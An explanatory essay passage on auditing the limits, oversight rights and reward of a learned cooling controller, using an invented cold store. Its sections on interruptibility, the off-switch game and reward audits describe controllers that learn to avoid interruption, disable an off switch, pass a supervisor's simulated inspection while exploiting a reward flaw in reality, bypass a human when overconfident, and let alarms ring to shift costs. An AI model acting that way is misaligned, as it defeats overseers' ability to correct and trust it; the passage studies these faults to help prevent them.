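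The overall 65% doesn't show an improvement on 45%, because the number of possible answers changed. The follow-up also found no significant difference between valid and invalid rules, so the bias towards approval may depend on the task. But when the rules were invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with runs that really did obey the rules. People had drawn good runs correctly and missed the bad one, which is a warning for anyone who approves a constraint after seeing a few good examples. One participant had a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it.

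Writing formulas is harder than reading them. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic, a related notation based on steps instead of clock time. When turning English into a formula, students got 47% of answers wrong and researchers 28%. When turning a formula into English, students got 23% wrong and researchers 15%. The study selected questions that had caused trouble in an earlier round, so everyday error rates may be lower.

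The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". In the invented warehouse, that would turn the quality manager's rule into F₍₀,₄₎(*T* ≤ −15), where the subscript means hours 0 to 4. A single reading of −15 or lower among the first five would satisfy this formula, whatever happened in the rest of the year.

### Limits collected from a working plant

Real limits can be more complicated than those in the experiments. Luo and colleagues drew up their list of limits with the facility managers and Trane, the company that supplied the building-management system. One limit on a water temperature was calculated from six other quantities using three nested minimums and maximums, and the managers could change some of those quantities. Another limit stopped the chillers from switching on and off more than once every 2 hours.

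Before turning a chiller off, the controller therefore had to predict whether the others could provide enough cooling for two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team instead used handwritten rules to set the number of running chillers. Removing a decision from a learned controller in this way is often the easiest way to enforce a limit. The team also left the chillers' rotation order to the existing system, because changes to the order had effects that lasted for weeks.

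The list of limits was wrong in places. Sometimes no action satisfied every limit, and the team had to work out which limits conflicted. They also found that some limits barred the learned controller from actions it would otherwise have chosen, even though the old rules had taken those same actions. They relaxed those limits with Trane. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both the old rules and the learned controller broke them, and overall the two kept to the sensor limits at similar rates.

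The team therefore achieved its energy savings under limits that it revised as it learned more. That is a sensible way to run a trial, but it means the experienced operators' first list did not reliably state what they required.

Reports of later deployments focus on energy. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (2025) claims that autonomous software from BrainBox AI, a Trane company, produced savings of nearly 15% at three grocery fulfilment centres, and that more than 30 further sites are planned. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14% to 21% from reinforcement learning in a working data centre. It also notes criticism that Google's earlier claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy lacked peer review and could not be reproduced. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For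 Economics* does not classify Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source.

None of these percentages shows how often a controller broke a limit. An owner considering such a system should ask for the breach rates of the old and new controllers, measured with the same sensors.

### Tracing each limit and testing it on example runs

A constraint audit checks each limit separately before deployment. Suppose the invented warehouse has three limits: the four-hour rule, a maximum of one compressor start every three hours, and the electricity contract's restriction on cooling power from 4 p.m. to 9 p.m.

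The auditor begins by tracing each limit to a source and an owner. Hobbs and colleagues take their limits from government regulations, the expectations of the people involved and earlier studies. In the invented warehouse, the four-hour rule might come from the supplier's storage instructions and belong to the quality manager. The power limit comes from the contract and belongs to the operations manager. The limit on starts might come from the compressor's manual, but it has no owner because nobody is responsible for the compressor. If the engineers later want to relax that limit, nobody has clear authority to decide.

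The next step is to restate each limit as runs that it allows and runs that it forbids. The quality manager should judge these runs before seeing how the code classifies them. Comparing two candidate versions of the invented rule gives:

| Run | Average of at most one warm hour a week | STL formula | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warm hour every week for 50 weeks | Allowed | Allowed | Sound |
| Two warm hours in a row every day | Forbidden | Allowed | Sound |
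| One 5-hour excursion in 50 weeks | Allowed | Forbidden | Spoiled |
| One 50-hour excursion in 50 weeks | Allowed | Forbidden | Spoiled |

The average is wrong in three of the four cases, including one where it forbids something harmless. Siu and colleagues recommend testing this kind of side-by-side choice, because people asked to approve a single rule tend to say yes.

Boundary cases need particular attention, and STL offers a way to find them. Besides a yes or no, it gives each run a margin. For the invented rule, the margin is:

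$$\rho=\min_{t}\;\max_{0\le k\le 4}\big(-15-T_{t+k}\big)$$

A positive margin is the number of degrees by which a run satisfies the rule. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating runs with very small margins and showing them to reviewers. In one such run, the temperature stays at −12 °C for four hours, reaches −15.1 °C for a single reading, and then returns to its normal cold level. The run's margin is 0.1 °C. The auditor can ask whether that one reading makes the stock safe, or whether the manager would want to inspect it.

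The auditor should also test how the code handles a restart and a sensor dropout. If a restart resets the count of warm hours to zero, a store in its fourth warm hour appears to be in its first. If a sensor drops out, the program may reuse an old reading, as Luo and colleagues' software did for short gaps, and a warming store would then look cold.

### Conflicting limits and misleading sensors

Limits that are each reasonable can be impossible to keep together. Suppose that on a hot day the invented store warms by 1 degree an hour while the evening power limit applies, and cools by 1 degree an hour after 9 p.m. If it is at −17 °C at 4 p.m., it is above −15 °C from 6 p.m. to midnight, and those six hours spoil the stock. If it starts at −18 °C, it is above −15 °C for exactly four hours, from 7 p.m. to 11 p.m.

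The stock rule and the power limit can therefore both be met only if the store is at −18 °C or colder by 4 p.m. The engineers have to put that derived limit into the code, preferably with some margin, because a controller that checks only the next hour will detect the conflict too late. On days when the compressor can't reach −18 °C in time, one of the original limits will have to be relaxed, and the owners should choose which one in advance.

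Luo and colleagues found some of their conflicts when the running system produced no action. The invented warehouse's engineers can look for conflicts earlier by taking a year of recorded states, listing the possible actions in each, and counting how many pass every limit. A count of zero means the limits conflict in that state. The engineers can also check which limits the old thermostat rules broke, and ask the owners whether anything bad happened when the rules broke them.

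A limit applies to a sensor reading, which isn't always the quantity the owner cares about. In one of the chiller plants, a sensor in the main supply pipe had to read 45 °F or lower for water leaving a chiller. The chiller's own sensor read 2 degrees higher than the one in the pipe. The learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F, and the pipe sensor read 45 °F.

Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, which is right if the chiller's sensor was at fault. But if the pipe sensor was reading too low, the controller was delivering water 2 degrees warmer than the managers allowed while appearing to stay within their limit. Telling these cases apart requires an independent thermometer. The team also found sensors stuck on one value and sensors that used different units from the limits.

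The invented warehouse's owners should check where its thermometer is. A thermometer beside the cooling unit may read −18 °C while stock near the loading door is at −13 °C, and training on that reading would not teach a controller to cool the door area. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a similar correction, in which researchers stopped assuming that a room had a uniform temperature and measured compliance at each rack of computers.

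Auditors should also check the command that reaches the equipment. In the chiller plants, the building-management system could alter a command after the learned controller's software had approved it, and the altered command might break a limit that the original had met.

### Loosening and removing limits

The auditor can find out what a limit costs by loosening it slightly in simulation, retraining the controller and comparing the bills. For a ceiling on an average, λ already gives the cost for a small change. In the earlier example, each extra warm hour allowed per week would save $60 a week. The owners can weigh that saving against what the limit protects. The operations manager, for instance, can use the cost of the evening power limit to judge how much a better contract would be worth.

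Some limits do not reduce performance. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) tested a program that managed investments in a simulated market, with a cap on how much it could trade each month. Removing the cap raised trading from about 20% to 60% but did not improve the return relative to risk. This is modest evidence for keeping the cap, since the test used only ten simulated histories. When removing a limit does not change performance, the reason may also be that the tests never reached the limit, so the auditor should check how often it came into play.

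Removing a limit altogether shows whether anything else would prevent the harm. The engineers should do this only in simulation, starting from states where the limit would take effect. Suppose they remove the four-hour rule from the invented warehouse and the stock stays sound because the old thermostat still switches on full cooling at −14 °C. The thermostat is then a second barrier, and they need to know this before someone disconnects it to save money.

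A good score in ordinary test runs is poor evidence that a check is working. Alzahrani's program had a check that rejected poor forecasts before using them. When he bypassed it, none of the performance measures revealed the change, and the largest fall in the portfolio's value was smaller than under any of the other attacks he tried. He used only five simulated histories, and the check itself had a flaw, so this doesn't show that such checks are useless.

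He proposes recording each conclusion as supported, unsupported, unresolved or not evaluated, together with the conditions under which it holds. The distinction between unsupported and unresolved is useful in a constraint audit. If removing a limit changes nothing because the tests contained no hot days, the auditor should record the conclusion as unresolved and add hot days to the tests.

### Finding harms that no limit covers

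All these checks start from the existing list, so they can't find a limit that nobody thought of. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to look for missing limits. One method, Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses that people want to avoid. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes working backward from those losses to constraints, and then to whatever enforces each constraint, such as a program, an alarm or a member of staff. Where nothing adequate enforces a constraint, the analysts design something that does.

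In STPA, the analyst then considers how each control action could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, mistimed, out of order, too long or too short. In the invented warehouse, starting the compressor too late leaves the store above −18 °C at 4 p.m., and restarting it too soon after a stop wears out the motor. The existing limits cover both. But the controller may also cool hard in the early afternoon, while people are inside loading the trucks. None of the three limits covers their safety, which matters more than the stock.

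Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to the neural-network autopilot and its filter before anyone had built them, and describe their analysis as the first of its kind. The analysis covers the ground station and the human pilot of the lead aircraft as well as the software. As backups to the filter, the planned test has a human safety pilot who can take control at any time and a separate system that switches off the experimental controls if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight.

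Analysts can't read the reasons for a learned controller's actions from its neural network, so Senczyszyn and colleagues split the task into phases and test each phase under worsening conditions. Their example is a simulated delivery drone that must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In the obstacle-avoidance phase, the drone succeeded in every run without wind, in 95% of runs at a wind speed of 4.5 metres a second, and in 55% at 9 metres a second.

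Even in still air, where the success rate was 100%, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres allowed. "Success" meant reaching the other side, so the success rate did not reflect breaches of the researchers' own distance constraint. They still judged the drone safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres a second, which is hard to reconcile with that constraint or with a 5% failure rate.

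The researchers' remedy was more training in wind and a new penalty for flying too close, but a penalty does not guarantee that the controller will never do so. They leave the results of that retraining to later work. They also acknowledge that their method can miss rare cases and that a simulation may leave out real-world hazards.

In the invented warehouse, the simplest protection for the loaders may be a door switch that stops the controller from increasing the cooling while anyone is inside. The switch adds a fourth limit, which needs an owner and the same audit, because a door left open on a hot afternoon would now stop the store from reaching −18 °C.

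## Who may decide, override and stop, and who answers for each outcome

Suppose someone wedges open the invented warehouse's loading door on a hot afternoon, and the door switch keeps the store from reaching −18 °C by 4 p.m. Someone has to decide whether to clear the loading area, bypass the switch or risk the stock. If the owners haven't agreed who makes that decision, it is left to whoever is nearest the control panel or, if nobody acts, to the controller.

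### Five rights and how people lose them

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, review learned software that schedules work in factories and computing clusters. They separate four rights: to specify the problem, to approve release, to intervene, and to change the system over its life. For a cooling controller, it is useful to distinguish two kinds of intervention: overriding a single action, after which the controller still chooses the next one, and stopping the controller, so that something else runs the whole process.

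| Right | Holder in the invented warehouse | How the holder can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the objective | The board, after hearing the outcome owners | An engineer or a tuning program picks the weights |
| Approve release | The board | Staff get used to copying the advice of a version on trial |
| Override an action | The operator on shift | The request arrives too late to refuse |
| Stop the controller | Anyone on site | Stopping it also cuts the cooling, so nobody dares |
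| Change the controller | The engineers, with the board's consent | The software retrains itself every night |

Lack of time is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the store is at −16 °C on a hot day and cools by 1 degree an hour at full power. Full cooling must start by 2 p.m. to reach −18 °C by 4 p.m. The controller plans to hold the store at −16 °C instead, which needs the operator's approval, but it doesn't request approval until 3 p.m. The operator can still refuse, but the store will then reach only −17 °C by 4 p.m., and the stock will spoil under the evening power limit.

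The deadline for asking should therefore be 2 p.m. minus the time an operator needs to read and answer the request. If no answer comes, full cooling should start, because the operator can still cancel it after wasting only a little electricity. The engineers should also fix the time of the request themselves, because training will favour asking late if refused plans earn less reward. Liu and colleagues apply a similar test to backup plans, which justify automation only if they can produce and recheck an acceptable alternative before the deadline.

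An operator can also have plenty of time but very little control. Liu and colleagues call control over what a schedule contains "technical authority". A learned output is binding if it fixes or removes a choice that no later step can restore. Under their rules, a software check that can only accept or veto a schedule doesn't share that authority. An operator who can only accept or reject a single cooling plan is in much the same position. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against inferring who holds a right from a person's presence alone.

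The right to stop the controller is useful only if stopping is safe. In the invented warehouse, the stop button should hand control to the old thermostat rules and leave the compressor running. A needless stop then means paying more for electricity for a few hours, so anyone on site can be allowed to press the button. Restarting the controller can require a manager.

### Overrides as training data

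When an operator takes over, the results also become part of the controller's training data. In the hypothetical warehouse, an alarm rings at −16 °C and the operator switches to manual mode. The engineers don't penalize the controller for energy used in manual mode, since the controller didn't select the actions that used it.

Suppose it costs $10 an hour to hold the store at −18 °C. With the cooling off, the store warms to −16 °C in two hours. The operator then runs the compressor at full power for two hours, at $30 an hour, and hands the store back at −18 °C. Over those four hours the owner pays $60 instead of $40, while the cost counted against the controller falls from $40 to nothing.

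The highest-scoring policy under this reward never cools the store and lets the alarm ring six times a day. The stock stays below −15 °C and the compressor starts only once every four hours, so it breaks neither the stock rule nor the limit on starts. The policy costs the owner an extra $120 a day and takes up half of every shift.

Charging the controller for all the energy, no matter who ordered it, fixes the problem. Letting the alarm ring then costs $60, while holding the temperature costs $40. Adding a fine for each alarm is riskier, because the controller would gain by keeping the thermometer at −16.1 °C, even if the stock by the loading door were much warmer.

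### Controllers that learn to avoid interruption

Research on interruptions has focused more on the opposite fault, in which a controller learns to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, and the robot earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for going out to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers set the rewards to favour carrying.

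Orseau and Armstrong propose to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the controller's own policy, so that it doesn't look like part of the task:

$$\text{INT}_{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid s)=\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here π is the policy the controller has learned, and π^INT is the policy it must follow when interrupted, such as "stop moving". The function *I*(*s*) indicates whether state *s* calls for an interruption, and θₜ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. A controller is safely interruptible if, in the long run, π becomes as good as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions.

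A controller that maximises the reward it actually collects can fail this test. In one counterexample, the discount factor γ is 0.5 and the controller chooses between two actions. The first earns a reward of 1 per step but leads to a state where interruptions happen, and the second earns 0.9 per step and avoids that state. Without interruptions, the first action has a discounted return of 2 and the second 1.8. If at least half of the interruptions take effect, the first action's return falls to at most 1.75, and the controller switches to the second.

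Whether a controller makes this switch depends on a detail of the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the value of each action in each state. After each step they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: }\; r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: }\; r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best action will come next, whatever really happens. Sarsa updates them using the action that did come next, which may have been imposed by an interruption. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if the next action in its target is drawn from the controller's own policy instead.

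The proof holds only under strong conditions. The reward must be correct, there must be finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the controller must try every action in every state infinitely often. To allow this exploration, interruptions must sometimes fail to take effect during learning, though less and less often. A real cold store needs a stop button that always works, so this kind of learning belongs in a simulator.

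*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any case where the action that happens differs from the one the policy chose. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds one term to the usual model, *P*_A(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* happens in state *s* under policy π. The term can describe an operator's override, a filter or a broken motor. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it run.

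They tested this last case in a small artificial task. A controller does a job in simulation or in reality, and can either complete it or exploit a flaw in the reward. In reality, the reward is 2 for completing the job and 3 for exploiting the flaw. In simulation, the rewards are 0 and 1. Before the real job starts, a supervisor runs the policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job, which carries a penalty of 3.

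Q-learning chose the real job and exploited the flaw in the reward everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching it. Ordinary Sarsa stayed in the simulation and exploited the flaw there, where nobody intervened. An evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, completed the job as intended in simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable despite its low score, because its behaviour makes the fault in the reward obvious.

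Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt show that evolution strategies, which are one such method, fully adapt to interruptions. These strategies may steer towards states with less supervision or change the policy so that it passes inspection.

Ignoring interventions can also be a fault. In a second task, a robot can drink whisky, which gives a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. The algorithms that left an off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. To get both right, the designers have to choose what counts as part of the environment. Q-learning learns about the interference if the log pairs each outcome with the action the robot chose, and ignores it if the log pairs the outcome with the action actually executed.

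For the invented warehouse, this means treating a worn compressor as part of the environment, so that the controller learns to prevent wear, and logging the operator's commands as the executed actions. If the log instead recorded the controller's choice when the operator overrode it, turning the cooling off at −16 °C would seem to make the store colder, and the controller might turn it off on a night when no operator came.

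Even with a correct log, Q-learning would be unsafe under the original reward. That reward doesn't penalize the energy used for full cooling when the operator orders it at −16 °C, so Q-learning would learn to let the store warm up until the operator steps in. Because the operator takes over every time, the controller also never learns what its own actions do above −16 °C. The engineers therefore need to penalize all energy use and simulate nights when nobody answers the alarm.

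### When deferring to a person pays

A more ambitious idea is to build a machine that does better, by its own objective, when it leaves its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot with three options. It can act at once, which is worth *U* to a human. It can propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's aim is to maximise value for the human, but it doesn't know *U*. Its gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is:

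$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^{H}(U)\,U\big]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where π^H(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*.

Suppose a new defrosting schedule in the invented warehouse has a 70% chance of saving $300 and a 30% chance of costing $500. Acting at once is worth $60 on average. If the manager can tell which case it is and refuses the bad one, waiting for the manager's decision is worth $210 on average, so Δ, the gain from waiting, is $150. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative with a perfectly rational human, and is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to it being negative.

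The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about *U*. If the manager allowed 70% of proposals at random, waiting would be worth only $42. If she judged each case but was wrong 42% of the time or more, acting at once would again be at least as good. If the machine is instead 99% confident of saving $300, acting at once is better once she is wrong more than about 1.7% of the time. A wrongly confident machine would therefore bypass a manager whose judgement it needs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explicitly states this dependence on well-calibrated confidence. It also points out that a machine with another source of the same information may do better to disable the switch, learn the answer from that source and then decide.

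The human in the original game also knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids shutdown. In the invented warehouse, the controller might have a sensor reading that shows the new schedule is safe today, while the manager, who sees only the average, would refuse it. Acting without asking then serves her better. The paper also shows that letting the machine and the person exchange a limited amount of information can make the machine defer less.

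This game doesn't describe an ordinary learned controller. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the result depends on a machine that already tries to maximise a human's utility, and that building one is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it would accept shutdown. A controller with a fixed reward treats the operator as part of its surroundings, so the owners should keep the stop button outside its control. The invented warehouse's controller sets only a cooling level, so it can't disable a separate switch, but it can still influence when people use the switch.

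A controller that prompts a takeover isn't always at fault. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that a machine never cause a shutdown request, because encouraging one is reasonable when the machine's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. For example, if the hypothetical compressor starts to fail, its owners want the alarm to ring early.

### Choosing outcome owners and what they sign

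None of these results shows who should set the reward or decide what counts as a bad takeover. For that, the decision owner needs people who answer for outcomes, and can start by listing the outcomes that matter, including harms found in the hazard analysis. Each outcome needs one named owner, and a deputy to cover holidays. The owner should be someone who learns of trouble early, bears some of its consequences and can act on it. If nobody meets all three conditions, the decision owner has to transfer a budget or some authority, because a new job title alone won't help.

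Suppose the board of the invented warehouse gives the ownerless compressor to the maintenance supervisor, together with the budget for repairs. The three outcome owners then sign these statements:

| | Operations manager | Quality manager | Maintenance supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The energy bill, including manual mode | The condition of the stock | The working life of the compressor |
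| Unacceptable result | Breaking the evening power limit, except to save the stock | More than 4 hours in a row above −15 °C | More than one start every three hours |
| Horizon | The financial year | Until the stock leaves | Ten years |
| Acceptable odds | A bill over budget in one year out of five | A 1% chance of losing the stock in a year | A 5% chance of failure in a year |
| Rights kept | To renegotiate the power limit | To order full cooling at any hour | To take the compressor out of service |

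Someone also needs to answer for the safety of the people who load the trucks, and the board should rank the limits that person sets above the others. Under this ranking, when the door is wedged, the operator clears the loading area before cooling the store, and nobody bypasses the switch to save stock.

If the quality manager won't accept any probability of loss, the board has to supply one, since no controller can bring it to zero.

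Owners will still disagree, sometimes about facts. If the two managers differ over how fast a full store warms up, they should measure it. If they agree on the facts and still disagree, the decision owner should weigh the cost against the risk. Suppose keeping the store 2 degrees colder costs $100 a week and lowers the chance of losing the stock from 2% to 1% a year. That is $5,200 a year to avoid an average loss of $4,000 a year. The operations manager calls it a waste, and the quality manager calls it cheap insurance. A 1-degree compromise might satisfy neither, since it might not provide half the reduction in risk.

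The board might reasonably pay the extra $1,200 to avoid a rare loss of $400,000. It should decide before training starts and write down its reason and the operations manager's objection, so that people can reconsider the decision if electricity prices double. Until the board decides, the old thermostat rules should stay in use.

### A Reward Report for the invented warehouse

These decisions need a place where people can find them a year later. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document with six sections, which the designers revise for as long as the system runs. It covers what the system optimises and why, who has a stake in it and how they can contest its actions, how the designers built and tested it, and what would trigger a review. The last section includes a changelog. An entry for the invented warehouse might read:

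| Section | Entry for version 2 |
|---|---|
| System details | Hourly cooling controller, on trial for 12 weeks on the board's authority. Contact: operations manager. |
| Optimisation intent | Lowest total cost over 10,000 hours. The reward subtracts all energy costs in every mode, $400,000 for each loss of stock and $60,000 for each compressor failure. Oversight measures outside the reward: alarms, takeovers, and temperature by the loading door. |
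| Institutional interface | Three outcome owners and a safety officer. The operator may override, and anyone may stop the controller. Loaders and customers can complain to the quality manager, who answers within a day. |
| Implementation | The state includes the number of warm hours in a row. The log holds the controller's choice, the executed action and the name of whoever ordered it. |
| Evaluation | 10,000 simulated hours with a heat wave, and a simulated month in which nobody answers the alarm. |
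| System maintenance | Monthly review, plus an immediate one after two takeovers in a week or any hour above −15 °C. Changelog: version 1 left manual-mode energy out of the reward, and in simulation the controller let the alarm ring six times a day. Version 2 charges for it. |

The oversight measures are useful partly because they are not part of the reward. Training does not directly optimize the number of takeovers, so a sudden rise is informative. The changelog explains the penalty for manual mode so that a future engineer who thinks it unfair to the controller does not remove it.

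Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with four systems, including BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. They ask, among other things, which outputs would make its designers take it offline and who can veto its public operation. These worked examples don't measure whether teams that write such reports build better systems.

### Whether naming owners helps

Liu and colleagues propose, as a testable claim, that a system is worth more over its life if each right belongs to named people who have the relevant information and answer for the consequences. They expect this to hold provided that those people can coordinate in time and the organisation can undo a bad decision.

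The latest version of their review covers work up to August 2026 and contains little field evidence on this point. The computer maker Lenovo rolled out a learned planning system across four plants and 43 production lines, with planners who review and modify the results. The disk-drive maker Seagate has run a scheduling system under operators' supervision since June 2022. The organisations divided decision rights differently, but none of the cases includes an estimate of what difference this made. The proposition rests instead on a theory that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published in 1997, which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens.

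Part of the claim, that signed statements from owners improve the specification, would be easy to test. Several engineering teams could each write a specification for the same simulated warehouse, half of them with signed statements from its owners and half with only a general description. The owners could then judge the resulting behaviour without knowing which team produced it. This test couldn't show whether owners use their rights well under pressure two years later.

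A signature doesn't prove understanding, since people in the temporal logic experiments often approved rules they had misread. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) cites research in which people relied too much on algorithms, or too little after seeing them make a mistake. An operator with a clear right to override may therefore use it at the wrong times.

A more serious objection is that a named person may be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent. The operator who answers six alarms a day in the invented warehouse can override every one, but can't change the reward that causes them. If the operator misses a seventh, investigators who ask only who was on shift will identify the operator and leave the fault in place. Naming the operator can make matters worse if everyone else then stops looking for the cause.

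The board can check for this by asking, for each unacceptable result, what its owner could have done, with what information and in how much time. Suppose the quality manager answers for the stock but may not break the evening power limit. If the store starts the evening too warm, the stock will spoil under that limit and she can't prevent it. The operations manager's statement therefore contains the exception "to save the stock", and the quality manager may order full cooling at any hour. If the board won't grant her that right, it shouldn't hold her responsible for that loss.

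### Legal duties of oversight

European law deals mainly with the rights to override and stop. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to ensure that people can oversee the systems during use. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers the ability to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to interrupt the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". In a cold store, the refrigeration has to keep working for the state to be safe.

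*Article 14*, an online edition that its publisher checked against the official consolidated text, shows no changes to the article since its adoption. The date it starts to apply has changed, however. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Stand-alone systems include those for employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

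The controller of an ordinary private cold store probably isn't on the high-risk list, but one used as a safety component in the electricity or heating supply could be. The owners should take advice before assuming either date is irrelevant to them.

Article 26 of the Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to carry it out. In a guide, SAIG takes this to mean that the person must be able to recognise a fault and step in promptly, so formally designating someone isn't enough. That partly answers the objection about blame without power. But a person can meet this standard and still have no say over the reward, so complying with the Act doesn't replace the owners' statements.

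Banks have supervised mathematical models for longer. Dixon lists SR 11-7, which US banking regulators issued in 2011, among the guidance that financial institutions use to validate and oversee their models. Regulators revise such guidance, so a bank should check what is in force before copying the 2011 text. Dixon criticizes such frameworks because they specify what to monitor and document but generally offer no method for calculating how much authority a model should have.

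His own proposal makes that authority a matter of degree:

$$u^{\text{Exec}}=\alpha\,u^{\text{AI}}+(1-\alpha)\,u^{\text{Ref}}$$

The decision carried out is a weighted average of the learned system's recommendation and that of a trusted reference method. The weight on the learned system's recommendation, α, changes with the evidence. If the invented warehouse's controller recommends 30 kilowatts of cooling and the old thermostat rules give 50, an α of 0.25 results in 45 kilowatts. Dixon advises setting α from independent checks and giving little weight to the system's own reported confidence.

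In Dixon's simulations, a policy that adjusts α over time did best in most conditions, but a simpler rule that quickly returns to the reference method did better when the learned system was consistently poor. The evidence comes from synthetic tests and a replay of financial markets, and the scoring favoured the adjustable policy because it optimised the same measure that Dixon used to score it.

Averaging also works less well for refrigeration than for investments. If the store needs 50 kilowatts to reach −18 °C by 4 p.m., the stock may spoil at 45 kilowatts just as it would at 30. A safer way to limit the controller's authority is to let it run the store alone in mild weather and leave hot days to the thermostat. The board would then have to decide who may extend the controller's authority to hot days, and on what evidence.

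## Comparing the reward with the owner's own judgements

The board of the hypothetical warehouse now knows who is responsible for the stock, the bill and the compressor, and what odds each will accept. That is enough to start testing the reward function before anyone trains a controller. Someone describes two possible weeks, an owner chooses the better one, and an engineer adds up the rewards for each week to check whether the reward function ranks them the same way.

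The more common test is to train a controller on the reward and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and explains that it can make a good reward look bad, because the training failed, or a bad reward look good. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The controller goes to A, as the user wants, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the controller goes to C, the state the user likes least. Asking the user to compare B and C would have revealed the error before deployment.

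### Eight checks and 19 driving papers

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the others is a warning. The last column shows how they apply to the invented warehouse's first reward, which left out energy used in manual mode.

| Check | A reward fails if | Invented warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | It pays for a way of behaving instead of a result, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Passes, but a $30 bonus for each very cold hour would fail |
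| Preference order | It ranks one run above another that everyone agrees is better | Fails: it prefers losing the stock to paying a very high electricity bill |
| Risk tolerance | It accepts worse odds than the owners would | Fails, as calculated below |
| Loopholes | It encourages a pattern of behaviour that nobody wants | Fails: letting the alarm ring makes cooling free |
| Missing outcomes | It leaves out something the owners care about | Fails: no stock and no compressor |
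| Redundant outcomes | Two terms count the same result | Passes, but charging for each compressor start and again for each failure would count wear twice |
| Trial and error | Engineers adjusted it until the behaviour looked right | Unknown without a record of earlier versions |
| Incomplete description | The reward, discount factor, step length or ending rule is missing | Fails until the engineers write down all four |

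The search for loopholes usually starts with a trained controller, but an engineer who suspects a particular loophole can check for it on paper by comparing the returns with and without the bad behaviour. In the alarm example, the return is $0 with the bad behaviour and −$40 without it.

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They judged that 13 of the reward functions included shaping, and that 2 more arguably did. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, overtaking or steering straight, and one penalised changing lanes. Good drivers usually do most of these things, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One of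 the research teams noticed that its car failed to take the best line because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track, which the reward encouraged.

For ten of the papers, Knox and colleagues tried to reconstruct the whole specification. Only one had published its reward, discount factor, step length and ending rule in full, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. They then had enough information on nine of the ten to compare the return for a car that stays parked with the return for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

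A reward for progress can do this if the reward for half a journey is larger than the penalty for crashing. The calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Discounting would usually favour the crash even more, because the penalty comes at the end of the drive.

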